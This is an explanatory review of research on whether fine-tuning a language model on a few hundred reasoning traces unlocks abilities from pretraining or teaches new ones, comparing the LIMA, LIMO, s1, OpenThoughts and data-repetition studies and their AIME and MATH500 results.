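# Does fine-tuning on a few hundred reasoning traces unlock knowledge from pretraining or teach something new?

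## The result that needs explaining

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a language model after it has learned from a very large amount of text. Developers use it to turn a model that continues text into one that answers questions or works through problems. In early 2025, two research groups each fine-tuned the same 32-billion-parameter model on about a thousand worked solutions or fewer, and its scores on a hard mathematics competition for school students rose by tens of percentage points. A thousand examples is very little to learn competition mathematics from. The model may already have been able to do the mathematics, with the examples only bringing the ability out, or the examples may have taught it something new. The disagreement over these explanations goes back to a 2023 paper about chat assistants and depends on how developers train these models.

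### From predicting text to writing solutions

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The model learns to predict each token, which is a word or piece of a word, from the ones before it. After each error, training slightly adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The corpus has trillions of tokens and contains much of what people have put on the internet, including worked mathematics.

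Pretraining produces a base model, which only continues text. Given a competition problem, it may write a solution, but it may instead write a second problem, because problem sheets are also common on the internet. Many developers then add mid-training, which keeps the next-token task but switches to a smaller, selected corpus, often rich in mathematics, code and worked reasoning.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes after pretraining. Developers collect prompts with good responses and train the model to reproduce the responses, again token by token. If the prompts are everyday requests, the result is an instruction-tuned model, which replies when a user asks it something.

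Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no example responses. The model attempts problems with known answers, a program checks each final answer, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. The best-known early reasoning models, OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1, were trained with large-scale reinforcement learning. R1's training used millions of samples over several stages, according to *s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

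A model of this type writes a reasoning trace before it answers. The trace is a solution that shows its intermediate steps, including checks and changes of approach, and is often thousands of tokens long. Because a trace is text, developers can use it as an SFT example for another model, and they call this distillation. The model that wrote the traces is the teacher, and the model that trains on them is the student. The student trains only on the teacher's text and does not go through the teacher's reinforcement learning.

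Researchers usually report pass@1, the chance that a single attempt solves a problem, averaged over a test set. They can estimate it from one attempt per problem or by averaging several, and on a small test this choice noticeably affects the score.

### LIMA and the superficial alignment hypothesis

The idea that a thousand examples might be enough began with work on chat models. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, Meta's base model, on 1,000 prompts with responses, about 750,000 tokens in all. They drew 750 of these examples from Stack Exchange, the how-to site wikiHow and a Reddit community for creative writing, wrote another 200 themselves, and took the last 50 from an existing collection of language tasks. They varied the subjects of the prompts as widely as possible but kept the responses to one style, that of a helpful assistant.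 They used no reinforcement learning.

Zhou and colleagues had crowd workers compare LIMA's responses with those of other models on 300 new prompts. The workers judged LIMA's response equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases, Google's Bard's in 58%, and that of DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in 65%. LIMA also did better than Alpaca 65B, the same LLaMA model fine-tuned on 52,000 examples. Perhaps more telling, LIMA could hold a conversation of several turns even though its 1,000 training examples included none, and it became much better at this when the researchers added 30 dialogues. Thirty examples seem too few to teach a model conversation from nothing.

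Zhou and colleagues drew a general conclusion, which they named the superficial alignment hypothesis. In its original wording, a model's knowledge and capabilities "are learnt almost entirely during pretraining", while alignment, the training that turns a base model into an assistant, "teaches it which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". A base model can imitate many kinds of writing, from forum quarrels to encyclopaedia entries, and on this view alignment selects the kind that a helpful assistant would produce. They added that if alignment is mostly a matter of style, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a pretrained model.

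The evidence was narrower than the claim, because crowd workers' preferences between two responses are weak evidence of whether tuning altered what the model can work out. An early forum post, *The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis is probably false*, complained that LIMA's results included no benchmark tests, that only the hypothesis's corollary was concrete enough to refute, and that even the corollary did not define "sufficiently" tuned. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) still counts imprecise definitions of "knowledge" and "capabilities" among the hypothesis's faults.

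This hardly mattered for chat, because few people doubted that LLaMA had learned its facts about travel or cooking in pretraining. Multi-step mathematics is a harder case, since most researchers at the time assumed that a model needed tens or hundreds of thousands of examples to become good at it.

### Two results on competition mathematics

The two groups that applied the idea to reasoning each included a *LIMA* author, Pengfei Liu in the first and Luke Zettlemoyer in the second. Both groups used the same main test, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), which is for high-school students who did well in an earlier round. Each exam has 15 problems, and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so answers are easy to check and lucky guesses are rare. There are two exams a year, so AIME24, the 2024 set, has 30 problems. Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, puts the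 historical median for human entrants at 4 to 6 correct out of 15, or roughly 27% to 40%. The second test, MATH500, has 500 competition problems of varying difficulty, many of them much easier than AIME's.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LIMO*, started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, Alibaba's instruction-tuned model. They took tens of millions of problems and removed those that a small mathematics model could solve in a few attempts. They then kept only problems that even strong reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 often failed to solve, and chose a varied subset of these. This left 817 problems in the first version of the paper, from February 2025. Humans wrote some of the candidate solutions, but many came from DeepSeek-R1, a smaller model distilled from it, and variants of the Qwen model trained on its own solutions. Ye and colleagues selected the solutions they judged best organised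 and most thoroughly checked.

After fine-tuning on the 817 traces, the model's score on AIME24 rose from 16.5% to 57.1%, and its score on MATH500 from 79.4% to 94.8%. In human terms it went from well below the median entrant to well above. (The abstract of the first version advertises a bigger jump on AIME24, from 6.5%, but that is the score of an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data.)

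The figures differ between versions of the paper. The project's page, GAIR-NLP's *LIMO* (2025), dates the revised paper to 30 July 2025. The new training set has 800 examples, and the model trained on them reached 63.3% on AIME24 and 95.6% on MATH500. In the revised paper, Ye and colleagues also ranked a pool of 2,125 problems by the quality of their best solutions and trained on the top 400, the top 800 and so on up to 2,000. Training on the top 400 raised the AIME24 score from 16.5% to 57.5%, and training on 2,000 raised it to 69.6%. About three quarters of the gain therefore came with the first 400 examples, but the later examples had lower quality scores, so their smaller contribution may partly reflect quality rather than quantity.

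The second result came from Muennighoff and colleagues. They gathered 59,029 questions, mostly mathematical, and had Google's Gemini Flash Thinking write a reasoning trace for each. They removed every question that either Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct or Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct answered correctly, then sampled 1,000 of the rest across 50 subject areas, favoring longer traces. Their automatic grader judged only 53.6% of the 1,000 solutions correct, but they kept the others because they wanted to convey the process of reasoning.

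They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on this set, named s1K, in 26 minutes on 16 Nvidia H100 GPUs, or about seven GPU-hours. The resulting model, s1-32B, scored 50.0% on AIME24, compared with 26.7% for the original model. Budget forcing, which makes the model reason for longer before it answers, raised the score to 56.7%. On MATH500, the original model scored 84.0% and s1-32B scored about 93%. According to the survey *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026), a later version, s1.1, replaced the Gemini traces with traces from DeepSeek-R1.

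| Training set | Examples | AIME24, before → after (%) | MATH500, before → after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO, first version | 817 | 16.5 → 57.1 | 79.4 → 94.8 |
| LIMO, revised version | 800 | 16.5 → 63.3 | 79.4 → 95.6 |
| s1K | 1,000 | 26.7 → 50.0 | 84.0 → 92.6 |
| s1K, with budget forcing | 1,000 | 26.7 → 56.7 | 84.0 → 93.0 |

Muennighoff and colleagues also trained a model on all 59,000 examples, which took 394 processor-hours. It scored 53.3% on AIME24, solving one more problem than the model trained on the 1,000 selected examples. A model trained on a random thousand from the same pool scored 36.7%. These comparisons are imprecise because the test has only 30 problems, each worth 3.3 points. The group's 95% interval for the effect of using the full pool instead of the selected examples runs from 13 points worse to 20 points better. The other 58,000 examples may therefore have been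 useless or quite valuable.

The two starting scores, 16.5% in the LIMO paper and 26.7% in Muennighoff and colleagues' paper, belong to the same model on the same 30 problems. Muennighoff and colleagues took one attempt per problem, with the model always choosing its most probable next token, so their scores correspond to whole problems, 8 out of 30 before training and 15 after. The LIMO scores don't correspond to whole problems, so they must be averages over several attempts. Because the two laboratories' measurements of the same model differ by ten points before any training, the gains are not a reliable way to rank the two methods. But both gains are considerably larger than that difference, so the effect is real, even if its exact size depends on who measures it.

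The Qwen model may also have seen the test problems before. AIME problems circulate online soon after each exam, and *MathArena* (2025), a project that tests models on newly released competitions, found evidence of contamination in AIME 2024. Both groups started from the Qwen model, so any answers it had memorised were there before fine-tuning. Memorisation alone would therefore not obviously raise the scores, unless fine-tuning also made recall more reliable. GAIR-NLP reports that the first LIMO model scored 44.6% on AIME 2025, which was held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. This is somewhat reassuring, because the model could not have memorised those answers in pretraining. However, the score is lower than the model's 57.1% on AIME 2024, and without a score for the untuned model, it does not show how much fine-tuning helped.

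### Where the student started, and who taught it

These experiments are harder to interpret because they started from different kinds of models. LIMA started from a base model, so its 1,000 examples were the only training after pretraining. LIMO and s1 started from a model that Alibaba had already instruction-tuned. Both papers loosely call it their base model, which could lead readers to credit pretraining with everything the model could already do. If the ability was already there, it may have come from pretraining, mid-training or instruction tuning, and comparing scores before and after fine-tuning cannot distinguish among the three.

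The other complication is that the traces came largely from reasoning models stronger than the student. Gemini Flash Thinking scored 60.0% on AIME24 when Muennighoff and colleagues tested it, and s1-32B with budget forcing scored one problem lower. The seven processor-hours exclude the computation Google used to make the teacher, just as LIMO's 817 examples exclude the reinforcement learning behind DeepSeek-R1. A small number of traces can still carry a lot of information, because each contains thousands of tokens of a capable model's work on a problem that the student, or a similar model, had failed to solve. "Only a thousand examples" accurately describes the size of the training set but is a less reliable guide to how much information the student received.

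More traces from a strong teacher do help. DeepSeek trained its own distilled 32-billion-parameter model on about 800,000 examples, and it scored 72.6% on AIME24. That is 16 points above the best s1 result, with 800 times as many examples. Any account of fine-tuning has to explain both the steep rise at the start and the slower one that follows.

The 2025 scores soon stopped being impressive. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists three large models, Beam, Inkling and GLM 5.2, at between 97.1% and 99.2% on the 2026 edition of the exam. But the improvement behind the 2025 scores still needs explaining. Muennighoff's group took a model that solved 8 of the 30 problems and trained it for less than half an hour on a thousand texts, nearly half of which ended in a wrong solution. The trained model solved 15. What did the examples change?

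## The case for unlocking

Many researchers believe that the examples changed how the model used what it had already learned. This is usually called elicitation, which means making a behaviour reliable when the model could already produce it within a stated number of attempts or amount of computation. On this view, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct had everything it needed to solve the seven extra AIME problems before it trained on the s1K traces.

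### The LIMO hypothesis

Ye and colleagues gave this view its best-known form, the Less-Is-More Reasoning (LIMO) hypothesis. It predicts that sophisticated reasoning will appear after very few examples if two conditions hold. The model must have acquired the knowledge the problems require during pretraining, and the examples must show how to use that knowledge, in solutions that split a hard problem into explicit steps and check them along the way. Ye and colleagues call the point at which the reasoning appears the elicitation threshold, and they claim that it depends on these two conditions rather than the task's difficulty.

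Long solutions matter because a language model does a roughly fixed amount of computation per token. A model that answers at once has little room to work, while one that first writes several thousand tokens can write down an intermediate result, build on it, and return to it if something goes wrong. Ye and colleagues call this room a "cognitive workspace", so in their revised paper length counts for 30% of a candidate solution's score. The rest depends on how often the solution uses checking words such as "verify", tentative words such as "perhaps" and connectives such as "therefore". The score doesn't depend on which theorems a solution uses, because they assume the model has already learned them.

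The hypothesis goes further than the one in *LIMA*, which claimed that tuning selects a format. A format mostly affects presentation. A model that knows the boiling point of mercury knows it equally well whether it replies as an assistant or as an encyclopaedia. A way of working through problems, by contrast, affects whether the answer is right. Ye and colleagues mostly describe the change as elicitation, but they also write that the model "learns to integrate meta-reasoning tasks into cohesive reasoning chains", which could mean unlocking an existing skill or combining existing skills into a new one.

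The claim about difficulty fits poorly with one of the paper's own results. A model trained on 400 examples reached 94.8% on MATH500, and training on 2,000 added only one more point. On the harder AIME24, the same increase in examples added 12 points. MATH500 had little room left for improvement, so this doesn't refute the claim, but it gives some reason to think harder tasks benefit from more examples.

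### Too little text to teach so much

The main argument for unlocking is that earlier training best explains what the tuned model knows. None of LIMO's 800 solutions is longer than 16,384 tokens, so together they have at most about 13 million. The Qwen team pretrained Qwen2.5 on 18 trillion tokens, more than a million times as many (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024). Ye and colleagues also checked that no training problem overlapped with the tests. A few hundred problems can't contain all the number theory, geometry and combinatorics that the tuned model uses, so it must have learned most of it earlier.

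Two other results from the same paper strengthen the argument. Training on mathematics alone raised the model's score on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 48.0% to 70.7%. Competition mathematics is unlikely to have taught the model much chemistry or biology. Fine-tuning the same Qwen model on 100,000 ordinary worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection, lowered its average over ten tests from 49.9% to 32.3%. If the model learned its mathematics from the fine-tuning set, a hundred times as many solved problems should have helped.

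Supporters can add that untuned models sometimes solve hard problems if given many attempts, and that fine-tuning can work with very small changes to the weights.

This is strong evidence that the examples didn't supply the mathematics, but few people claim they did. A more plausible alternative to unlocking is that the examples taught a method, such as trying several approaches and checking each result. A short method can apply to thousands of problems, including problems in chemistry. The model also went through LIMO's examples 15 times, which gave it a good deal of practice. The NuminaMath result fits this explanation too, because ordinary solutions seldom show false starts or second thoughts, and training on 100,000 of them might remove whatever habits of this kind the model had. The small size of the training set is therefore much stronger evidence that the facts came from pretraining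 than that the method did.

### Three strengths of the claim

"The ability was already there" can mean several things, which an example helps separate. Suppose a problem asks for the last three digits of 3^2024. By Euler's theorem, a standard result in number theory, 3^400 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 1,000. Since 2,024 is five times 400 plus 24, the answer is the last three digits of 3^24, which are 481.

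The weakest form of the unlocking claim is that the knowledge is latent, meaning that the model has Euler's theorem in its weights and can state it when prompted, even if it never uses the theorem to solve this problem.

A stronger claim, called latent steps, is that the model can carry out each inference when the situation calls for it. For example, it can reduce the exponent from 2,024 to 24 if a prompt tells it to use Euler's theorem, and it can calculate 3^24 if another prompt asks for it.

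The strongest claim, latent competence, is that the untuned model can already manage the whole process but doesn't do so by default. On this view, it can pick the theorem without a hint, notice a mistake in the multiplication, drop an approach that isn't working, and keep this up for thousands of tokens on problems far harder than this one.

A model can get most individual steps right and still rarely complete a long solution correctly. Suppose a solution needs 50 steps and the model gets each one right 95% of the time, independently of the others. It will complete only about 8% of its solutions without an error. If it also catches and repairs four out of five of its errors, each step is effectively right 99% of the time, and the model completes about 61% of its solutions correctly. Real solutions are more complicated, but a habit of checking could in principle produce a jump as large as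 LIMO's without any improvement in the individual steps.

If the model already had that habit, fine-tuning unlocked an existing ability. Otherwise, fine-tuning taught the model a new way to control steps it could already perform, and both camps could fairly cite the result as support.

The evidence so far supports the three claims to very different degrees. Latent knowledge is close to certain for most of the mathematics involved. Latent steps are also likely, since the untuned model already solved roughly four fifths of MATH500, which would be hard to do without getting many steps right. But the size of the training set and the MATH500 score provide little evidence about latent competence. A model can do well on moderately hard problems without ever needing to recover from a long, mistaken line of reasoning.

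### The same traces on an older model

Ye and colleagues tested the first condition of their hypothesis by repeating the fine-tuning on Qwen1.5-32B-Chat, an earlier Alibaba model that should know less mathematics. It is the same size as Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and, they state, has the same architecture. After training on the 817 traces of the first version, the older model scored 10.0% on AIME24 and the newer one scored 57.1%. With the 800 traces of the revised version, the scores were 9.2% for the older model and 63.3% for the newer one. On MATH500, the older model reached about 65%, compared with 95.6% for the newer one.

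The paper gives no score for Qwen1.5-32B-Chat before the training, so the gain from the traces is unknown. But even after training, it scored below the *untuned* newer model on both tests, so the traces couldn't make up for whatever Qwen1.5 lacked.

Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to pretraining, and the two base models do differ before any later training. The table compares the base models' mathematics and science scores, from the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, with the AIME24 scores that Ye and colleagues measured after fine-tuning the corresponding chat or instruction-tuned models on the 800 traces. It also includes two other sizes of Qwen2.5 that the group fine-tuned. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH is the larger set from which MATH500 comes, and MMLU-STEM is a multiple-choice test of science and mathematics.

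| Model | GSM8K, base (%) | MATH, base (%) | MMLU-STEM, base (%) | AIME24 after LIMO traces (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-32B | 78.5 | 36.1 | 66.5 | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 79.1 | 42.6 | 62.5 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 92.9 | 57.7 | 80.9 | 63.3 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 91.5 | 62.1 | 82.7 | 68.3 |

The two models with weak base scores stayed near the bottom after fine-tuning, although one is ten times the size of the other and they come from different generations. The two with strong base scores did well. This is good evidence that what a model can do before fine-tuning largely determines what it gains from the traces.

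The comparison by Ye and colleagues is weaker evidence that the cause lies in pretraining, because the models they compared had already been through Alibaba's post-training. Qwen's announcement of Qwen1.5 describes training its chat models on preferences between responses, using DPO and PPO. Qwen2.5 also went through preference training, but its post-training included a great deal of mathematics. The *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* lists more than a million supervised fine-tuning examples, including step-by-step mathematical solutions filtered for correctness and 70,000 new logical reasoning queries. The team then trained on about 150,000 pairs of good and bad responses in areas such as mathematics and coding, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning.

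These later stages may have contributed a lot. The 32-billion-parameter base model scored 57.7% on MATH and the instruction-tuned version 83.1%. The 25-point gap is only a rough guide because the team may have prompted the two models differently, but it is larger than the 22-point gap between the Qwen1.5 and Qwen2.5 base models on the same test.

The newer model was also trained more on writing long responses. Its developers built datasets for this and raised the maximum response length to about 8,000 tokens, from about 2,000 in Qwen2, the generation between the two. LIMO's traces would have fitted in Qwen1.5's context window, which is 32,000 tokens according to Qwen's model card. But being able to take in a long text doesn't mean a model has been trained to write one, and LIMO's second condition is meant to get the model to write at length.

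Two instruction-tuned models generated part of Qwen2.5's pretraining corpus, particularly text on mathematics and code. Its pretraining may therefore have already included something like distillation. If the generated text contained worked reasoning, more of the reasoning method could have been latent in Qwen2.5 before fine-tuning than in a model pretrained only on human writing.

A more basic limit of the experiment is that it can't distinguish unlocking knowledge from teaching a new skill. We would expect the same result if the traces taught Qwen2.5 something new, because learners need prerequisites too. A calculus course does little for students who can't do algebra, but that doesn't mean the students who pass already knew calculus. Distinguishing the two accounts would require knowing what each model could do before fine-tuning, which Ye and colleagues measured only with ordinary test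 scores. Without an independent measure of "knowledge", supporters of the unlocking hypothesis can also dismiss any model on which a few hundred examples fail by saying that it didn't know enough.

### From s1 to a theory of post-training

Yang (2026), a co-author of *s1*, draws the strongest conclusion from that experiment. Yang's Stanford doctoral thesis, *Continually Self-Improving AI*, argues that if 1,000 examples are enough for strong reasoning, the reasoning must already be in the pretrained weights. On this view, fine-tuning only teaches the model to "format its existing reasoning ability" as an explicit chain of thought. In the terms above, this is a claim of latent competence. Yang compares it with the superficial alignment hypothesis and concludes that pretraining sets the ceiling for everything that comes later.

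The thesis also draws on the many wrong answers in s1K. If they do little harm, the model can't be learning mainly from the answers. Yang infers that fine-tuning "is about learning reasoning patterns rather than correct answers". That seems right, but it counts against the claim that fine-tuning only teaches format. If the model learned reasoning patterns from the traces, it may have learned part of how to reason. A trace with a wrong final answer can still contain hundreds of sound steps in a sensible order.

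The argument about the ceiling also proves less than it seems to. Yang writes that no amount of later training can elicit a capability the model never acquired in pretraining, which is true by the meaning of "elicit". The s1 experiment can't settle the open question of whether later training can do anything besides elicit capabilities. Yang also leaves open whether any set of 1,000 examples could match the score DeepSeek got with 800,000. If the capability was entirely latent, it is not obvious why so many more examples should help.

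Nathan Lambert, who works on training open models, defends a broader, looser version of the idea in Interconnects' *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He argues that post-training, which covers everything developers do to a model after pretraining, extracts and amplifies valuable behaviours the base model already has. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which teams start with a new chassis and engine, then spend the year improving the aerodynamics and other systems. The best teams gain more during the season than from one chassis to the next. His example is OLMoE Instruct, an open model whose average score on a set of tests rose from 35 to 48 between two versions while most of the pretraining stayed the same.

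Lambert thinks the superficial alignment hypothesis has some of the right intuitions for the wrong reasons. He agrees that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially. But the *LIMA* experiments were about style, and he points out that gains on chat evaluations don't always carry over to harder capabilities. He also rejects the word "superficial". Training a base model with reinforcement learning on some mathematics problems can produce one that writes out full chains of thought and does better on a range of reasoning tests. He considers this a deep change in behaviour, even though its raw material came from pretraining. He has similar reservations about *LIMO*, because he thinks the history of deep learning should make people suspicious of any suggestion that less data is better.

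Lambert's best argument is about efficiency. Developers of open models used to fine-tune on millions of mathematical solutions (one well-known dataset had about 14 million), and most of the improvement came early. Reinforcement learning on a few thousand problems now gets higher scores. Lambert takes this as a sign that training mostly reinforces what is already latent in the model, since teaching mathematics from scratch should take more data. The comparison somewhat overstates the efficiency of reinforcement learning, because the model makes many attempts at each problem and learns from all of them, so a few thousand problems can produce a very large number of solutions.

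Lambert's theory is also easier to defend than Yang's because he defines elicitation more broadly. He counts mid-training as part of post-training, so his "elicitation" includes much of what other researchers would call teaching, even continued training on a large selected corpus of mathematics. He also accepts that post-training can teach new skills, but writes that it is difficult to know when skills are entirely new and "often safer to assume the model has seen them at pretraining". That is a sensible working rule for building a good model quickly, but anyone who applies it is assuming an answer to the question that the LIMO and s1 results raised.

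## The case for new learning

Researchers who argue for new learning accept that Qwen2.5 learned its theorems in pretraining, but they deny that fine-tuning only selects among things the model can already do. If it did, a few hundred examples should bring nearly the whole gain, because selection shouldn't take much instruction. Training on more examples tests that prediction.

### Style settles early and reasoning does not

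A few months before LIMO and s1 appeared, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, fine-tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families. The tasks were grade-school mathematics, coding, following detailed instructions, and multihop questions, in which a model must find one fact and use it to find another. For each task, they increased the training set from 100 examples up to 10,000, or to as many as the task had.

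Accuracy followed a power law, P ∝ D^(1/b), where P is accuracy, D is the number of examples and b is a constant fitted to each model and task. Ten times as many examples multiply accuracy by 10^(1/b). If b were 5, a model that scored 30% after 1,000 examples would score about 48% after 10,000. The law can't hold indefinitely, because accuracy can't exceed 100%, but it has no threshold after which more examples stop helping.

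To see what the extra examples improved, Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the mistakes that Llama 3 8B made before fine-tuning and after training on 100 examples, 1,000 examples and the full set. Formatting improved quickly and levelled off at about 100 examples. Mistakes in reasoning and arithmetic kept falling up to the full set, which for mathematics had 7,500 examples. The researchers conclude that the superficial alignment hypothesis is "at best, an over-simplification".

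They also showed that chat evaluations can be misleading. They trained one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 grade-school mathematics problems. The LIMA copy solved 14.7% of the test problems and the mathematics copy solved 46.5%. Yet when GPT-4o compared the two copies' answers on the same problems, it rated the LIMA copy's answer better 84.4% of the time and the mathematics copy's answer better 0.24% of the time.

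*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* answers such criticism by defining the hypothesis formally. A simpler reply is that unlocking may be gradual. A model that solves a type of problem 20% of the time may need a lot of practice to reach 90%, and its score would rise steadily as it practiced.

One of Raghavendra and colleagues' own experiments looks like unlocking. They wrote questions about 100 news events from after Llama 3 8B's knowledge cutoff. The base model answered 8% of the direct questions correctly, and 32% after fine-tuning on multihop questions that contained no news from after the cutoff. The fine-tuning hadn't supplied those answers, so the model must have guessed them or already picked them up in pretraining.

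### Harder problems need more traces

The grade-school solutions in that study are short, and the results might differ for long reasoning traces. Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on up to 20,000 traces from DeepSeek-R1 and divided the 30 AIME24 problems into four tiers. The untuned model solves the easy problems more than half the time, and models tuned on about 1,000 traces do the same for the medium ones. Nearly every model failed on the extremely hard problems, and the hard tier contains the rest.

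The table gives average scores over repeated attempts. The last two rows show models released by OpenThoughts, an open project that builds datasets of reasoning traces. Both started from the same Qwen model.

| Training traces | Easy, 4 problems (%) | Medium, 10 (%) | Hard, 12 (%) | Extremely hard, 4 (%) | All 30 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.9 | 13.8 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 14.6 |
| 100 | 40.6 | 8.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 8.3 |
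| 500 | 96.9 | 82.5 | 11.5 | 0.0 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 | 98.4 | 93.4 | 28.4 | 0.8 | 55.7 |
| 2,000 | 100.0 | 92.5 | 38.5 | 0.0 | 59.6 |
| 10,000 | 100.0 | 97.5 | 52.1 | 0.0 | 66.7 |
| 20,000 | 96.9 | 93.8 | 49.0 | 0.0 | 63.8 |
| 114,000 (OpenThinker-32B) | 100.0 | 95.0 | 47.9 | 0.0 | 64.2 |
| 1 million (OpenThinker2-32B) | 100.0 | 97.5 | 64.6 | 0.0 | 71.7 |

About 1,000 traces are enough for the medium problems. This is partly true by definition, because Sun and colleagues used models fine-tuned this way to select those problems, but that doesn't explain a jump from 14% to 93%. The topic of the traces hardly mattered, since 1,000 traces on algebra, calculus or geometry alone all produced overall scores between 51% and 59%. The model probably didn't learn new mathematics from them, because calculus solutions contain little that would help with the exam's geometry or combinatorics.

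Models seem to learn the hard problems gradually, with practice. Between 1,000 and a million traces, the score rises by roughly 12 points for each tenfold increase, and Sun and colleagues put the plateau at about 65%. Scores on the extremely hard problems stayed at or near zero throughout. DeepSeek-R1 solved those problems in only about 9% of its attempts, so there was little to learn from its traces. Models released in 2026 score close to full marks on the newest exam, so the limit probably lay with the fine-tuned models and DeepSeek-R1 rather than with language models in general.

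Fine-tuning on 100 traces made the model perform worse than no fine-tuning, which counts against the idea that fine-tuning just turns on an ability the model already has. But five passes through 100 traces, in batches of 32, is only about 16 weight updates, so the model may not have finished changing from one style of solution to another.

Sun and colleagues also broke two of the hard problems into steps. One asks for a distance inside a tetrahedron, which requires finding the tetrahedron's volume. When they asked for the volume alone, the LIMO model got it wrong in all eight attempts and s1.1 got it right in two. QwQ-32B, an Alibaba reasoning model trained with reinforcement learning, got it right every time. This counts against the claim that the steps are already latent in the model, at least for long calculations. Learning to check its work is of limited use to a model that can't do the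 calculation reliably. Eight attempts is a small sample, though, and the LIMO model did once solve the whole problem.

Supporters of unlocking can cite another measurement by Sun and colleagues. The model trained on 2,000 traces solved 83% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, and the model trained on 20,000 solved 80%. The average score rose over the same range, so the later traces seem to have made the model more reliable without widening the range of problems it could solve. The effect of the first 2,000 traces is harder to explain as a gain in reliability alone, because the untuned model solved only 33% of the problems at least once in eight attempts, although it might have solved more with many more attempts.

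### LIMO against larger datasets

Ye and colleagues had an answer to the argument from scale. In the first version of their paper, the Qwen model averaged 72.8% over ten tests after training on LIMO's 817 examples, but only 58.3% after training on OpenThoughts' 114,000. They blamed the lower score on poorly chosen problems. This comparison matters more than the one with NuminaMath because DeepSeek-R1 generated OpenThoughts' solutions and many of LIMO's. If 817 traces of this kind really did better than 114,000, it would be hard to argue that more traces teach more.

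That result hasn't held up. When Sun and colleagues tested both models on AIME24, the first LIMO model scored 53.8% and OpenThoughts' own model, trained on the 114,000 examples, scored 64.2%. Ye and colleagues had measured 50.2% for the model they trained on the same data. The 14-point gap suggests a problem with how they trained or tested it. Their scores on other tests also look suspicious. On GPQA, their 32-billion-parameter OpenThoughts model scored 42.9%, below the untuned model's 48.0%. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten and colleagues, 2025) reports 44.1% on GPQA's Diamond subset for a model of only 7 billion parameters trained on the same dataset.

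Guha and colleagues then built a much larger set, OpenThoughts3, with 1.2 million traces from QwQ-32B. They ran more than 1,000 experiments to choose the sources of questions, the filters and the teacher. Scores kept rising as they increased dataset size from 316 examples to 31,600. Training on OpenThoughts3 raised Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's score from 15.0% to 69.0% on AIME24 and from 8.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2025. When they trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on LIMO or s1.1 instead, it did worse on AIME 2025, a coding test and GPQA. The OpenThoughts3 model also scored higher on AIME24 than Ye and colleagues reported for their 32-billion-parameter model trained on 800 examples.

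An earlier model in the OpenThoughts series trained on 17,000 traces and scored 14.3% on AIME24, no better than the untuned 7-billion-parameter model. So the "thousand examples" result may depend on having a large student. The later progress can't all be credited to more traces, because the questions and the teacher changed too. Guha and colleagues also found that using 16 different solutions per question generally worked about as well as using more questions with fewer solutions each. The additional traces therefore don't have to cover more mathematics, and they seem to give the model practice in a method more than they teach it the subject.

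Outside mathematics, *OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) applies a similar approach to multi-step computer tasks. Qwen3-8B's score on a test of repairing real software rose from 26.3% after 31,600 examples to 39.7% after 100,000, with no sign of a plateau.

The finding that data quality matters has held up better than the claim that more data is unnecessary. NuminaMath's 100,000 ordinary solutions still look like poor training material. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models*, a survey by Yu, Guo and colleagues (2026), concludes that the structure and quality of reasoning data matter more than its scale, and that extra data can sometimes do harm. But much of the evidence it cites for small datasets comes from LIMO and s1 themselves. The survey finds studies on both sides of whether fine-tuning teaches new abilities, including some in which tuned models solve a wider range of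 problems when given many attempts.

### New examples or more practice

A larger dataset usually means more training. Sun and colleagues trained on each dataset for five passes, so the model with 20,000 traces had 200 times as many weight updates as the one with 100. Its higher score might come from the extra updates rather than the extra traces.

*Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues, 2026) compares training once on many reasoning traces with training repeatedly on fewer, keeping the number of updates at 51,200. "Long-CoT" means long chain of thought, the kind of reasoning trace used in LIMO and s1. Olmo3-7B, an open base model, averaged 17.2% on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and GPQA after training once on each of 51,200 traces, and 38.4% after training 128 times on each of 400 traces.

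This is the best answer so far to the argument from scale. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest that repetition may bring out abilities the pretrained model already has, though they call the cause an open problem. Part of the effect is certainly due to format. The Olmo model finished only 24% of its solutions within the 30,000-token limit after one pass through the large dataset, compared with about 89% after 32 passes through a smaller one. A model that reaches the limit before finishing can't give a final answer, so it can gain many points just by learning to finish.

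But new examples still mattered. Qwen3-8B did best with 3,200 traces and Qwen3-4B with 6,400. With only 400 traces, repeated to keep the number of updates the same, Qwen3-8B's average fell from 37.6% to 30.4% and Qwen3-4B's from 29.1% to 12.4%.

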